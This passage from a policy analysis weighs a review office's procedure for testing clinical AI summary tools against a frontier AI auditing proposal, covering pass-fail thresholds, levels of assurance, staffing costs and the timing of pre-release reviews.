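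The test for severe errors should stay pass or fail, because a sample of 600 summaries is too small to support five grades. A tool with a true severe-error rate of 0.5% would make at most one such error in 20% of tests, and a tool with a rate of 0.2% would do so in only 66%, so a single test could easily give the worse tool the better grade.

### Checking the procedure against a frontier audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies. Its plan matches much of the office's procedure. Auditors set their criteria in advance, companies can repair faults before auditors publish the results, and certificates lapse when a system changes materially. Companies may not view, keep or train on test cases without permission. The review office could easily copy another of the paper's suggestions, which is to plant recognisable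 data in the test cases so that auditors can later detect whether a model has trained on them.

The proposal's scope would be harder to copy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. The developer may have a version with fewer safeguards for a particular customer, or use a more capable model internally. Reviewing one tool is probably enough for a start-up that makes only one, but at a frontier developer it would miss models that cause harm before anyone applies to release them.

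The proposal's four levels of assurance also show how little a short review can establish about an evasive company. At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months and can find carelessness, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. The third could catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues did not consider it feasible in January 2026. A reviewer who suspects deception therefore can't confirm or rule it out with another ordinary test, which strengthens the case for refusal.

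If a tool is repaired before its results are published, readers may see only the final result. The review office would therefore also publish the first result and the number of attempts, so a hospital could distinguish a tool that passed on the first try from one that needed three.

The office's procedure goes further than the proposal, whose auditors would report conclusions and recommend repairs but would not decide whether a company may release a model. ARI, a US advocacy group, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict, or pause" deployment in the most serious cases. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the think tank does not want to give the government a standing veto, and that the government already has one. If that is right, written rules would limit a power that officials now use without them.

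### The cost in staff and delay

If a clinician needs 15 minutes to mark a summary, two clinicians need 300 hours between them to each mark 600. That is 1,200 readings, close to the number in the Dutch study. Three tests take 900 hours. With 200 more for writing the pass standard, advising and deciding, the whole review takes 1,100 hours, or $110,000 at $100 an hour. A single pass-fail test would cost less than a third as much.

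Monthly checks add 1,200 hours a year, more than the three tests combined. Desai praises a new assurance service that retests AI agents every quarter. Testing 600 summaries every quarter would take the office as much time as its monthly samples, but a new fault could go unnoticed for longer.

Frontier audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level of assurance and $1 million or more for the second level, and stress that these figures are very uncertain. A leading developer can afford that, but many small companies can't. A public reviewer could pay for small applicants' tests from a common fund and save the most expensive tests for products that could do serious harm.

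Delay may cost the hospitals more than extra markers would. If the tool saves five minutes per summary, each week without it takes about 580 more hours of doctors' time. Four full-time clinicians need two weeks to mark a test. Eight would need one week, which would shorten the three tests by three weeks in total without adding any marking hours.

A frontier reviewer may have no such flexibility. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the government cut its request for pre-release access from 90 days in an earlier draft of the June order to about a month in the final version. On the review office's schedule, one test, a four-week repair and a fresh retest take ten weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into a month. Automated tests can be much faster than tests by clinicians, and Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable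 5 in under three weeks. Even so, a developer that wants both advice and a fresh retest within the month should give reviewers access while it still has time to change the model.
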